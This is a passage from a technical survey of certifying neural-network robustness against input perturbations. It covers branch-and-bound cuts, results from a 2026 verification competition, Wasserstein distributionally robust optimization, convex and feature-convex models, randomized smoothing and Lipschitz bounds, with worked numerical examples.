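A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some solutions of the relaxation. The joint constraint a₁ − a₂ ≤ ½ is one such cut, and it makes the relaxation of the two-neuron example exact. Like a split, a cut enters the bound through a multiplier, which is 2 in this case.

Finding useful cuts is harder than using them. BICCOS, a 2024 method included in α,β-CROWN, derives them from parts of the search that have already been certified. Suppose the search has certified the part where neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. Any harmful perturbation must then satisfy s₁ ≤ s₂, and this inequality can help exclude other parts.

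Domain clipping (2025) uses linear bounds to shrink the set of perturbations that still need checking. In the two-neuron example, one valid bound is g(δ) ≤ δ + 1. If the full score difference is g(δ) − 1.2, a harmful perturbation must satisfy δ ≥ 0.2. On the interval from 0.2 to 1, the first neuron is always active, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of −0.2 on the score difference, which certifies the prediction without splitting any neuron.

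According to Chiu and colleagues, branching, cuts and clipping can tighten the bounds significantly for small radii but typically become less effective as the radius grows. The number of unstable neurons rises quickly, and each one's relaxation becomes looser.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition runs all programs on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, each instance consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks had from about a hundred to 138 million parameters and included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and small vision transformers. The benchmarks' average time limits ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes per instance. The table shows the four highest-ranked programs and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

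| Program | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

SuperSimple runs a gradient attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. The contrast is sharpest on 200 instances from two residual networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. With 100 seconds per instance, both programs found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none. This comparison overstates the benefit of branching, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

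The overall share of instances solved is weak evidence about image classifiers, because almost a third of the instances came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. The participants also voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, contributed a harder test based on six convolutional networks that he had trained for certified robustness. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 5 percent of the 60,000 images, but the rate varied widely. For two CIFAR-10 networks with a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, the results were:

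| Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network has a lower certified accuracy but may be the more robust of the two. Because timeouts leave some cases undecided, its true robust accuracy is between 60.3 and 74.6 percent, and the standard network's is between 66.0 and 72.6 percent. For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 instances from all six networks and deliberately included many slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and the basic program solved 11, all by finding counterexamples.

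The competition's organizers cannot fully check the answers. A program that reports a violation must supply the input, which the organizers run through the network. But they can detect a false claim that a property holds only if another program finds a counterexample or the designers know the answer in advance. Programs earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The organizers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT.

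### Stress tests with known answers

The provably robust networks of Troxell and colleagues let us check these claims. In May 2026 the researchers ran five verifiers on 225 robust instances, allowing ten minutes per instance on a 32-core machine. The table gives the number of correct answers for the main ReLU designs.

| Design | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
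| At least one neuron of each pair active | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | unsupported |
| Convex score difference | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | unsupported |
| Pairs of neurons with different biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Radius close to the exact limit | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Layers that shrink the perturbation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No verifier was best on every design. General-purpose verifiers can also miss a short proof, as the instances with a convex score difference show. Because the difference is convex and only a few inputs affect the scores, evaluating the corners of the box is enough to decide these instances. The verifiers instead relax many unstable neurons, and none of them solved all 22 instances.

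Troxell and colleagues also looked for features that predict timeouts, including the share of unstable neurons and the effective number of inputs that influence the result. They measure the effective number of inputs by dividing the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient by its squared ℓ2 norm and averaging over sampled perturbations. For the gradient (3, −4), this gives 49/25, or about 2. When few inputs mattered, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate. This fits the theoretical result that difficulty grows with the input dimension, although the theorem concerns worst cases and the experiment shows only a correlation.

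For the instances close to the exact limit, a mixed-integer program first found the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. When the radius was 99.9 percent of that size, several verifiers wrongly classified the network as not robust. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Earlier competitions had a related problem. They accepted counterexamples slightly outside the allowed set, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly.

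A false claim of robustness is more dangerous, since a user may rely on it. In a separate test with radii above the exact limit, Troxell and colleagues found that a popular verifier made such claims. The cause was a programming error in how it handled properties joined by "or", such as misclassification into any one of several wrong classes. The developers have since fixed the error. Proofs that an independent program can check would help expose such errors, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring these proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

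## Duality over probability distributions

Exact search closes the duality gap by splitting the problem into parts, and the number of parts can grow exponentially. Another way to remove the gap is to let the attacker choose a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a single perturbation. The objective is then linear in that distribution for any network.

### From a perturbation to a distribution

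For a distribution μ on U, let E_μ[g(δ)] be the average of g when μ generates δ. Then

max { g(δ) : δ ∈ U } = max { E_μ[g(δ)] : μ is a distribution on U }.

An average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged, so the right side is never above the left. The two sides are equal when a distribution puts all its probability on a worst perturbation. Anderson and colleagues prove this and also prove that if an optimal distribution is spread over finitely many perturbations, each of them is a worst perturbation.

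The new objective is linear because mixing two distributions mixes their averages in the same proportions. In the two-neuron example, δ = 0 gives 0 and δ = 1 gives ½, so an equal mixture of the two gives ¼. The peak at the midpoint, δ = ½, does not matter, because the mixture puts no probability there. (Randomizing removed the gap in the training game for the same reason.)

Optimizing over distributions requires one variable for every perturbation in U, and so infinitely many. The dual minimizes a single variable m subject to g(δ) ≤ m for every δ in U. There is no duality gap, but checking whether a given m satisfies these constraints is the certification problem again. Lifting the problem to distributions therefore helps only if some other structure reduces it to finitely many variables and constraints.

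### Min-max representations

Anderson and colleagues, who minimize the network's output, find that structure in its form as a minimum of maxima of affine functions. For maximization, the matching form is a maximum of minima, which always exists because the negative of a ReLU network is also a ReLU network:

d(δ) = maxᵢ hᵢ(δ), where hᵢ(δ) = minⱼ (aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ).

Each component hᵢ is concave. On the interval from −1 to 1, the two-neuron example has two components:

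g(δ) = max { 0, min(2δ, 3/2 − δ) }.

It is now enough to consider distributions with one perturbation δᵢ per component. If λᵢ is its probability, the problem is to maximize Σ λᵢ·hᵢ(δᵢ). The products of λᵢ and δᵢ are troublesome, but the substitution uᵢ = λᵢδᵢ removes them. For a norm ball of radius ε, the problem becomes

maximize Σᵢ minⱼ (aᵢⱼ·uᵢ + bᵢⱼλᵢ) subject to ‖uᵢ‖ ≤ ελᵢ, λᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ λᵢ = 1.

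This is a finite convex program, and for the maximum norm or the sum norm it is a linear program. Its solution also yields a worst-case perturbation, uᵢ/λᵢ, for any component with positive probability.

The dual applies the Fenchel counterpart to each component separately. It looks for the smallest α such that every component has a slope vᵢ with

σ(vᵢ) − hᵢ∗(vᵢ) ≤ α,

where hᵢ∗ is the concave conjugate of hᵢ. There is no gap because every component is concave. The Fenchel dual of the whole network left a gap because it had to use a single slope for all the components at once.

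In several dimensions, a closed formula for these conjugates would require listing the vertices of a polyhedron, which is NP-hard in general. Anderson and colleagues avoid this by representing each conjugate through extra dual variables. In the example, a single weight is enough. Any weighted average of 2δ and 3/2 − δ is nowhere below their minimum, so with weight t on the first function and radius 1, the dual-norm formula gives the bound

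(3/2)·(1 − t) + |3t − 1|.

At t = 1/3 this equals 1, the true maximum.

The theorem requires U to be bounded and the dual to satisfy a form of Slater's condition. The treatment of the conjugates also requires each affine function to attain the inner minimum or maximum somewhere. Linear programs can identify any functions that never attain it, and removing them does not change the model.

### Polynomial in the size of the representation

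Anderson and colleagues describe their method as the first for general ReLU networks and their alternative representations to give tight certificates in polynomial time. The running time is polynomial in the number of affine functions aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ, but their theorem does not bound how many of these functions a given network needs.

The number of affine functions needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Any affine function that the network computes on some region must appear in the list, because a finite list of other affine functions cannot reproduce it there. The network |δ₁| + … + |δ_d| needs only 2d hidden neurons, but it has a different slope for each of the 2^d combinations of signs. With 20 inputs, a network of 40 hidden neurons therefore needs more than a million affine functions, whatever the conversion method. If a polynomial-time algorithm could convert every ReLU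 network, certification would also take polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

Once a network is in this form, the lifting to distributions is not essential either. One can solve a separate concave problem for each component and keep the largest value, as with a single maximum of affine functions. Anderson and colleagues mention a version with an integer variable for the component and call it inefficient in general, but that variable has only as many values as there are components. Their single program combines the separate problems elegantly, but those problems are easy because of the representation.

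The experiments use models trained directly in min-max form, not ReLU networks converted to it. One model, with 10 components of 10 affine functions each, controls a vehicle approaching an intersection. It learned from 500 trajectories of a hand-written expert policy. The method proved that the controller brakes in every state in a four-dimensional box where another vehicle is approaching or crossing the intersection.

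The other model distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s and has 15 components of 15 affine functions each. The test certifies only the 3s. Anderson and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the smallest that reached similar accuracy on unattacked images. Certifying one image at one radius took an average of 0.48 seconds for the min-max model and 3.67 seconds for the ReLU network with α,β-CROWN. The min-max model also had larger certified radii.

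This comparison is weak evidence about the two certification methods, because each ran on a different model. The min-max model was also trained with adversarial attacks of radius up to 0.05, and the ReLU network with attacks of radius up to 0.3. Since α,β-CROWN is exact when it runs to completion, the larger certified radii may come from the model and its training. Anderson and colleagues leave more efficient conversions of ReLU networks to future work.

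### A budget for the whole distribution

So far the distribution had to stay inside U. Distributionally robust optimization instead lets an attacker change the distribution of the data and limits the total change. The usual measure of this change is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average cost of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the cost is the distance moved, the attacker may move some data far and leave the rest alone, as long as the average distance is at most ρ.

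For data points x₁, …, x_N and a loss f, the worst expected loss within this budget equals

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/N) Σᵢ max over δ of [ f(xᵢ + δ) − γ‖δ‖ ] }.

The single variable γ is a penalty per unit of distance. For any γ, the loss the attacker reaches by moving a data point, minus the penalty for the move, is at most the inner maximum. The average penalty is at most γρ, so the expression is an upper bound for every γ. The bound is exact at the best γ because the expected loss and the average distance are both linear in how the attacker distributes the probability.

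Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, proved equality for losses that are a maximum of concave functions. Two independent papers soon removed this requirement. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allow very general costs and require only that the loss be upper semicontinuous with a finite average over the original data. Every continuous loss on a finite dataset meets this condition. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, cover costs equal to any power p ≥ 1 of the distance. If the loss grows faster than the cost, the worst case is infinite. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extended the duality to several budgets at once.

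For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, if γ is at least ‖w‖∗, moving a data point never raises the loss by more than the penalty for moving it. If γ is smaller, the attacker gains without limit by moving a point far enough. The best γ is therefore ‖w‖∗, and the worst expected loss is the ordinary average loss plus ρ‖w‖∗. The norm is now outside the loss, as in standard regularization. In the earlier example with w = (1, −2), a margin of 1 and a budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm, the worst loss is 0.313 + 0.3 = 0.613, compared with 0.403 when the whole data point may move by at most 0.1. The attacker approaches 0.613 by moving a tiny share of the probability very far.

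### Average and pointwise budgets

The two-neuron example shows how an average budget differs from the pointwise budget used in adversarial training. The data point is at −½, where g is 0. With a pointwise budget of ½, the point must stay between −1 and 0, where the largest value of g is 0. With an average budget of ½, the attacker can leave half the probability in place and move the other half by 1, to the peak at ½, where g is 1. The average distance moved is then ½, and the average of g is ½.

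The dual proves that no attacker can do better. At γ = 1, the inner problem maximizes g(δ − ½) − |δ|, which is 0 at δ = 0 and δ = 1 and negative everywhere else. The bound is therefore 1·½ + 0 = ½. For smaller γ, the inner maximum is at the peak and the bound is 1 − γ/2. For larger γ, the bound is γ/2, so γ = 1 minimizes it. These values also satisfy the optimality conditions of Blanchet and Murthy. The attacker moves probability only to maximizers of the inner problem and, because γ is positive, uses the whole budget.

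For a single data point, this dual is the same function of the multiplier as the Lagrangian dual with a penalty on the norm. In the earlier example, with the data point at −¼ and radius ½, the Lagrangian dual gave a bound of 2/3, while the true maximum was ½. But 2/3 is the exact maximum of the expected loss when only the average distance is limited to ½. The attacker achieves it by moving 2/3 of the probability to the peak, a distance of ¾, and leaving the rest in place. The Lagrangian's gap is therefore the amount the attacker gains from being allowed to split a data point's probability between locations.

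According to Gao and Kleywegt, whenever a worst distribution exists for N data points, there is one that splits at most one of them, between two locations. If the loss is concave and the transport cost is convex, splitting does not help, because moving the whole point to the average location gives at least as high a loss at no greater transport cost.

Charging for a higher power of the distance makes long moves more expensive and brings the result closer to the pointwise one. For the data point at −½:

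| Limit on the attacker | Worst average of g |
|---|---|
| Average distance at most ½ | 0.5 |
| Average squared distance at most (½)² | 0.25 |
| Average cubed distance at most (½)³ | 0.148 |
| Every distance at most ½ | 0 |

*A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts the version in the first row with the one in the last row, which uses the type-∞ Wasserstein metric. Under that metric, the worst case over distributions is the average of the pointwise maxima, so the last version is equivalent to the original problem.

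An attacker with a pointwise radius of ρ also satisfies an average budget of ρ, so the Wasserstein value is an upper bound on the pointwise worst case, though possibly a loose one. For example, if the full score difference is g − ¼, the data point at −½ is safe at radius ½, but the average-budget bound is ¼ and does not certify it.

### The maximization that remains

The dual has only one variable, but evaluating it at a given γ requires maximizing f(xᵢ + δ) − γ‖δ‖ over δ for every data point. As with the Lagrangian dual, this problem is non-concave for a neural network, so a local search may give a total too low to be a valid bound.

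Blanchet and Murthy call the one-variable problem easy to work with, and in their applications it is, because the inner maximum has a simple form. For example, they bound an insurer's probability of ruin. For the probability of any closed set of outcomes, the inner maximum is max(0, 1 − γrᵢ), where rᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the set.

This formula gives a classifier's worst-case error rate when the set consists of the misclassified inputs. Suppose four test points lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from the nearest misclassified input, and the average budget is 0.1, or 0.4 in total. The attacker starts with the closest points, uses 0.3 to move the first two, and has enough left to move a quarter of the third point's probability mass. The worst-case error rate is therefore 2.25/4, or 56 percent, and the dual gives the same value at γ = 2.5. With a pointwise radius of 0.1, the error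 rate would be 25 percent. The calculation is easy once the distances are known, but finding them for a ReLU network is hard because it requires computing the smallest perturbation that causes each point to be misclassified.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn eliminate the inner maximum when the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions. Each concave function has its own slope and conjugate for every data point, and the result is a finite convex program. Without concavity, the same program still gives an upper bound. For the two-neuron example with the data point at −½ and a budget of ½, the program gives a bound of 1 when g is treated as one function, and the exact value, ½, when g is split into its two concave components. Anderson and colleagues use the same representation, so a large network may again need an enormous number of components.

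### A quadratic penalty for smooth losses

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the inner problem tractable in a different way. They charge for the squared Euclidean distance, fix a high price γ in advance, and accept whatever budget results. The inner problem is then to compute

φ_γ(x) = max over δ of { f(x + δ) − γ‖δ‖² }.

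If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, then its curvature in any direction is at most L. The penalty subtracts 2γ from this curvature, so the penalized loss is strongly concave when 2γ is greater than L, even if the original loss is not concave. The penalized loss then has a single maximum, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

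A unique maximizer also solves the problems with applying Danskin's theorem to adversarial training, because the gradient of φ_γ with respect to θ exists everywhere and changes smoothly with θ. Sinha and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on the average of φ_γ approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for smooth non-convex problems, up to an error that depends on how accurately one solves the inner problem. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as training without perturbations, about the same as other adversarial training.

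The method needs a large penalty γ, which limits it to small perturbations. We can smooth the two-neuron example by replacing each max(0, t) with log(1 + exp(kt))/k, whose curvature is at most k/4. Only the first neuron adds positive curvature, at most k/2, so any γ above k/4 makes the inner problem strongly concave. Since the slope never exceeds 2 in absolute value, the best perturbation has length at most 1/γ. The guarantee covers perturbations up to 0.4 for k = 10, but only up to 0.04 for k = 100. As k grows, the function approaches the original network and the range of perturbations covered shrinks to zero.

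### Why the penalty fails at a ReLU kink

For the ReLU network itself, no price is high enough. Let f be piecewise linear along some line, and suppose its slope increases by s > 0 at a point k. Compare the penalized loss F(δ) = f(δ) − γδ² at k with its average at k − t and k + t, for t small enough that there is no other kink between them. The kink raises the average by st/2 and the penalty lowers it by γt²:

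½·F(k − t) + ½·F(k + t) − F(k) = st/2 − γt².

This is positive whenever 0 < t < s/(2γ), so the segment between the two outer points passes above the graph at k, and F is not concave for any γ. A larger γ only shrinks the interval in which concavity fails, because the linear term is larger than the quadratic one close to the kink.

A local search can therefore still fail. Let the data point of the two-neuron example lie at −0.001, and let γ = 10. At δ = 0, the penalized value is 0 and every small move lowers it, but δ = 0.1 moves the input to 0.099 and raises the penalized value to 0.198 − 0.1 = 0.098. The search fails in this way whenever the data point lies less than 1/(2γ) to the left of the kink, and for γ ≥ 2 it misses a gain of up to 1/γ. A larger γ makes such failures rarer and smaller in this example but does not rule them out.

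The penalized maximum can also be hard to compute for every penalty weight γ. Sinha and colleagues prove NP-hardness for ReLU networks only when the perturbation is confined to a box, but the scaling argument of Froese and colleagues extends the hardness to the penalized problem. Suppose a network h has one hidden layer and no biases, and the data point is at zero. If h(δ) > 0 for some δ, then scaling δ by a small enough factor s > 0 gives a penalized objective of s·h(δ) − γs²‖δ‖², which is also positive. Deciding whether the penalized maximum is above zero is therefore as hard as deciding whether h is ever positive, for every γ.

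### The certificate and its range

Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations. They use the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals t for positive inputs and exp(t) − 1 for negative ones, so its slope has no jump at zero. For a network of this kind, any γ for which one can compute φ_γ exactly gives a bound on the test set:

average over test points of max { f(x + δ) : ‖δ‖² ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ(x).

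The bound holds for every ρ, and it equals the worst expected loss under an average budget of ρ when ρ is the average squared length of the perturbations that attain φ_γ. It limits the average loss but does not by itself certify the prediction for any particular image.

A second theorem covers unseen data. With high probability, the worst expected loss over all distributions near the true one is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ on the training data, plus an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training points. Sinha and colleagues concede that this error term may be too large to be practical in security-critical applications, because it grows with the network's complexity, and they omit it when they plot the certificate.

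On MNIST, they trained a convolutional ELU network with γ set to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image (9.21). With this γ, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98 percent of the training data. Every method they compared reached at least 99 percent accuracy on unperturbed test images, and theirs was the most robust under projected gradient attacks. For the other 2 percent of the training data, gradient ascent may have stopped below the true value of φ_γ, so even here the computed certificate is not fully rigorous.

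Halving γ allows larger perturbations, but concavity then failed for more than 10 percent of the data. Sinha and colleagues say that in this range their method becomes a heuristic like the other methods. Networks trained with it still did better against imperceptible attacks than networks trained on maximum-norm attacks, but they did worse against large attacks, especially those measured in the maximum norm.

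The convergence guarantee does not cover costs based on the maximum norm. Subtracting a multiple of the squared maximum norm does not add negative curvature in every direction, because a small change to any entry other than the largest leaves the norm unchanged. Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic algorithm for these costs. They describe efficient training of networks that are certifiably secure against large perturbations as an open question.

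## Models designed so that the worst case can be computed or bounded

Sinha and colleagues had to replace the ReLU with a smooth activation to make their inner problem tractable. Other methods change the model more drastically, so that a short formula or a convex program gives its worst case.

### Feature-convex classifiers

A spammer wants a filter to let spam through and has no reason to make it block ordinary mail. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, build a two-class classifier for such one-sided threats. It predicts the sensitive class, such as spam or malware, when a score s(x) is positive. If s is convex, an attacker who wants to lower it has to minimize a convex function, which is easy. This is the same as maximizing the score difference −s, which is concave in the perturbation, so Fenchel duality would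 leave no gap.

A certificate needs even less. A convex function is nowhere below its tangent, so

s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) + ∇s(x)·δ ≥ s(x) − ‖∇s(x)‖∗·‖δ‖,

and the prediction cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < s(x)/‖∇s(x)‖∗.

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and works for any norm. At a kink, any subgradient can replace the gradient.

For example, let s(x) = x + 2·max(0, x − 1) − ½. At x = 2 the score is 3.5 and the slope is 3, so the certified radius is about 1.17. The score doesn't reach zero until x = ½, a distance of 1.5, because the slope is only 1 below x = 1. A convex solver would find the exact distance but would take longer.

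The sign rule for input-convex networks guarantees that s is convex. The inputs outside the sensitive class then form a convex set, which is restrictive. For harder images, Pfrommer and colleagues therefore apply a convex network to the features (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour in the dataset. The combined classifier need not be convex in x. A change in the input changes the features by at most √2 times as much in the Euclidean norm, twice as much in the sum norm, and the same amount in the maximum norm. Dividing the certified radius by the factor for the chosen norm keeps it valid.

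The certificate protects only the sensitive class. Making ordinary mail look like spam requires raising the convex score s. Maximizing such a score over a box is as hard as maximum cut, and the tangent bounds the score only from below. Adding a positive constant to s enlarges every certified radius but causes more false alarms. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare models using the constant that gives both classes equal accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

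For sum-norm perturbations, the certified radii were similar to or larger than those of every competing method on four datasets. For maximum-norm and Euclidean perturbations, they were comparable to those of specialized methods but not the best. The dual norm helps explain the difference. For sum-norm perturbations, it is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, which tends to shrink as the number of inputs grows, while for maximum-norm perturbations it is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries.

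One of the datasets represents malware files as images with one pixel per byte, so a sum-norm radius of r covers arbitrary changes to about r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that this has little immediate practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes.

It is unclear how much the convexity requirement reduces accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 training set, no cat image is a weighted average of dog images, or vice versa. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, as a result, some input-convex ReLU network classifies all the cat and dog training images correctly. But the network they trained without the extra features reached only 73.4 percent training accuracy, and they leave closing this gap as an open problem. Even a perfect fit to the training images would not guarantee good accuracy on new ones.

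### Convex training of two-layer networks

An input-convex network is convex in its input, but its training problem is still non-convex in the weights. Convex training does the opposite. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is equivalent to a convex problem if the network is wide enough. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, restate the result for networks of the form Σ αⱼ·max(0, uⱼ·x), trained with any convex loss plus the penalty (β/2)·Σ(‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²). Three steps explain why it works:

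1. *Fix the activation pattern.* A neuron is active on some training points and inactive on the others. As long as this pattern stays the same, the neuron's outputs on the training data are linear in u, and keeping the pattern only requires linear inequalities on u.
2. *Combine the two layers.* If α is positive, α·max(0, u·x) equals max(0, v·x) with v = αu, so the product of two unknowns disappears. The cheapest way to split v into α and u has a penalty of β‖v‖. Neurons with negative α work the same way, with a vector w that enters with a minus sign.
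3. *Merge similar neurons.* If two neurons have the same pattern and the same sign, adding their vectors gives one neuron with the same outputs on the training data and no larger penalty.

This leaves one v and one w for each activation pattern, and the problem is convex in all of them. Its solution converts back into a network with at most n + 1 neurons for n data points.

The number of patterns can be enormous, so in practice one samples a subset. For n data points of rank r, there are at most 2r·(e(n − 1)/r)^r patterns, or about 4·10²⁵ for 1,000 points of rank 10. Bai and colleagues show that with a sample size proportional to n, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the training loss. With 1,000 points and both tolerances in their theorem set to 0.1, about 20,000 patterns are enough. They acknowledge that the theorem does not directly limit the distance from the true optimum.

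Convexity in the weights does not make the inner maximization easier. If the neurons have biases, convex training could return the network in the two-neuron example, which is neither convex nor concave in δ.

Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, handle perturbations with an extra constraint. Every neuron must keep its activation pattern for every allowed perturbation of the training data. For the maximum norm, this means v·x ≥ ε‖v‖₁ at each training point where the neuron is active and v·x ≤ −ε‖v‖₁ where it is inactive, with ‖·‖₁ for the sum norm. The network is then affine on the ball around each training point xₖ. If cₖ is its slope there and yₖ = ±1 is the label, the dual-norm formula gives the worst-case hinge loss:

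max(0, 1 − yₖ(cₖ·xₖ) + ε‖cₖ‖₁).

Since cₖ is linear in the vectors v and w, the problem is convex and contains no maximum over δ. The worst-case training loss is exact for every network that satisfies the constraints. But the constraints exclude any network with a kink inside one of the balls, so they may exclude the best robust network. The optimal value is therefore an upper bound on the optimum of adversarial training. The layerwise relaxations, by contrast, allow every network but overestimate its loss.

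The constraint is severe in high dimensions. If a neuron's weights all have the same absolute value, the hyperplane where it switches must be at least ε√d away from every training point in Euclidean distance. With 784 pixels and a radius of 0.1, this distance is 2.8, while the average MNIST image has a Euclidean norm of only 9.2. These hyperplanes may still lie close to test images, so the method does not certify predictions on new data.

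In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) make the ReLU version practical for larger problems by sampling patterns and replacing the constraints with penalties. They report that constraint violations are negligible, but with any violation the formula may no longer give the true worst case. Retraining the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 image classifier with this method improved its accuracy under attack. The radius in that experiment limits changes to the features entering those layers, not to the pixels.

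Kuelbs and colleagues also derive a version that computes the worst case exactly instead of bounding it, by replacing the ReLU with the quadratic 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47. A network with one hidden layer of such neurons can represent only quadratic functions of its input, however wide it is. This limits the model, but it makes the worst case over a Euclidean ball tractable by the S-lemma. They prove that a semidefinite program trains a sufficiently wide network to the true robust optimum. On a breast cancer dataset, the robust model kept 76 percent accuracy under a maximum-norm attack of size 0.9, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of model without robust training. This was a single-step attack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

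### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does not restrict the network but changes how it is used. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common class. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter helped popularize the method in 2019.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the network returns the top class on a noisy copy of x. The certificate comes from asking how far this probability could fall at x + δ if the network were replaced by any function h with values between 0 and 1 and the same average p at x. Let q₀ and q_δ be the probability densities of the noisy inputs around x and x + δ. The adversary's problem is then to

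minimize ∫ h(z)·q_δ(z) dz  subject to  ∫ h(z)·q₀(z) dz = p,  0 ≤ h ≤ 1.

Both integrals are linear in h, so this is a linear program with one variable for every possible input z. The problem depends on the network only through the number p, so the network's shape no longer matters.

With a multiplier λ for the equality, the Lagrangian is

λp + ∫ h(z)·(q_δ(z) − λq₀(z)) dz.

Setting h to 1 wherever q_δ is below λq₀, and to 0 elsewhere, minimizes the Lagrangian. For Gaussian noise, the ratio q_δ/q₀ depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, so this h equals 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other. If λ is chosen so that h averages p at x, then h is feasible and the duality gap is zero. Statisticians know this result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

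If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the lowest possible probability at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), with the Euclidean norm. The top class cannot change while this is above ½, that is, while

‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The linear program has no gap, but it covers far more functions than the network itself. Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0, and the network returns the top class exactly when |z| ≤ 0.82. With σ = 0.5, the top class again has probability 0.9. The smoothed prediction changes at a distance of about 0.82, but the certificate extends only to 0.64 because it must also hold for a network with a single threshold.

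Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified, since p is unknown and one can only estimate a lower limit for it. Even if all n noisy copies receive the same class, one can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p ≥ 0.001^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, the largest certifiable radius is therefore about 1.23 with 1,000 samples and 1.91 with 100,000. Pfrommer and colleagues note that smoothing typically requires thousands of samples per input and that its certificates hold only with high probability. The predictions are also random, so an attacker who can query the classifier repeatedly at a perturbed input will eventually see an error.

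For maximum-norm perturbations, the certified radius shrinks as the dimension grows. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.64 contains a maximum-norm ball of radius only 0.64/√d, which is 0.023 for 784 pixels and 0.012 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. To certify a maximum-norm radius of 0.1 on 784 pixels with p = 0.9, σ would have to be about 2.2, more than twice the full range of a pixel, and few networks could still recognize the image. Bai and colleagues, citing a 2020 result by Blum and colleagues, also consider smoothing better suited to Euclidean attacks. A sum-norm ball of radius 0.64 lies inside the Euclidean one, so the certificate also holds for the sum norm at the same radius.

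The noise can also have a different strength in each input coordinate. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) certifies this case by rescaling the coordinates so that the noise is equally strong in all of them. The certified region is then an ellipsoid that extends further in the directions with more noise.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its value never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. For a score difference d with this property,

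d(δ) ≤ d(0) + K‖δ‖,

so the prediction is safe against that class for every perturbation smaller than −d(0)/K, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores in the Euclidean norm, K is at most √2·L. Once the constant is known, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, certification costs one forward pass.

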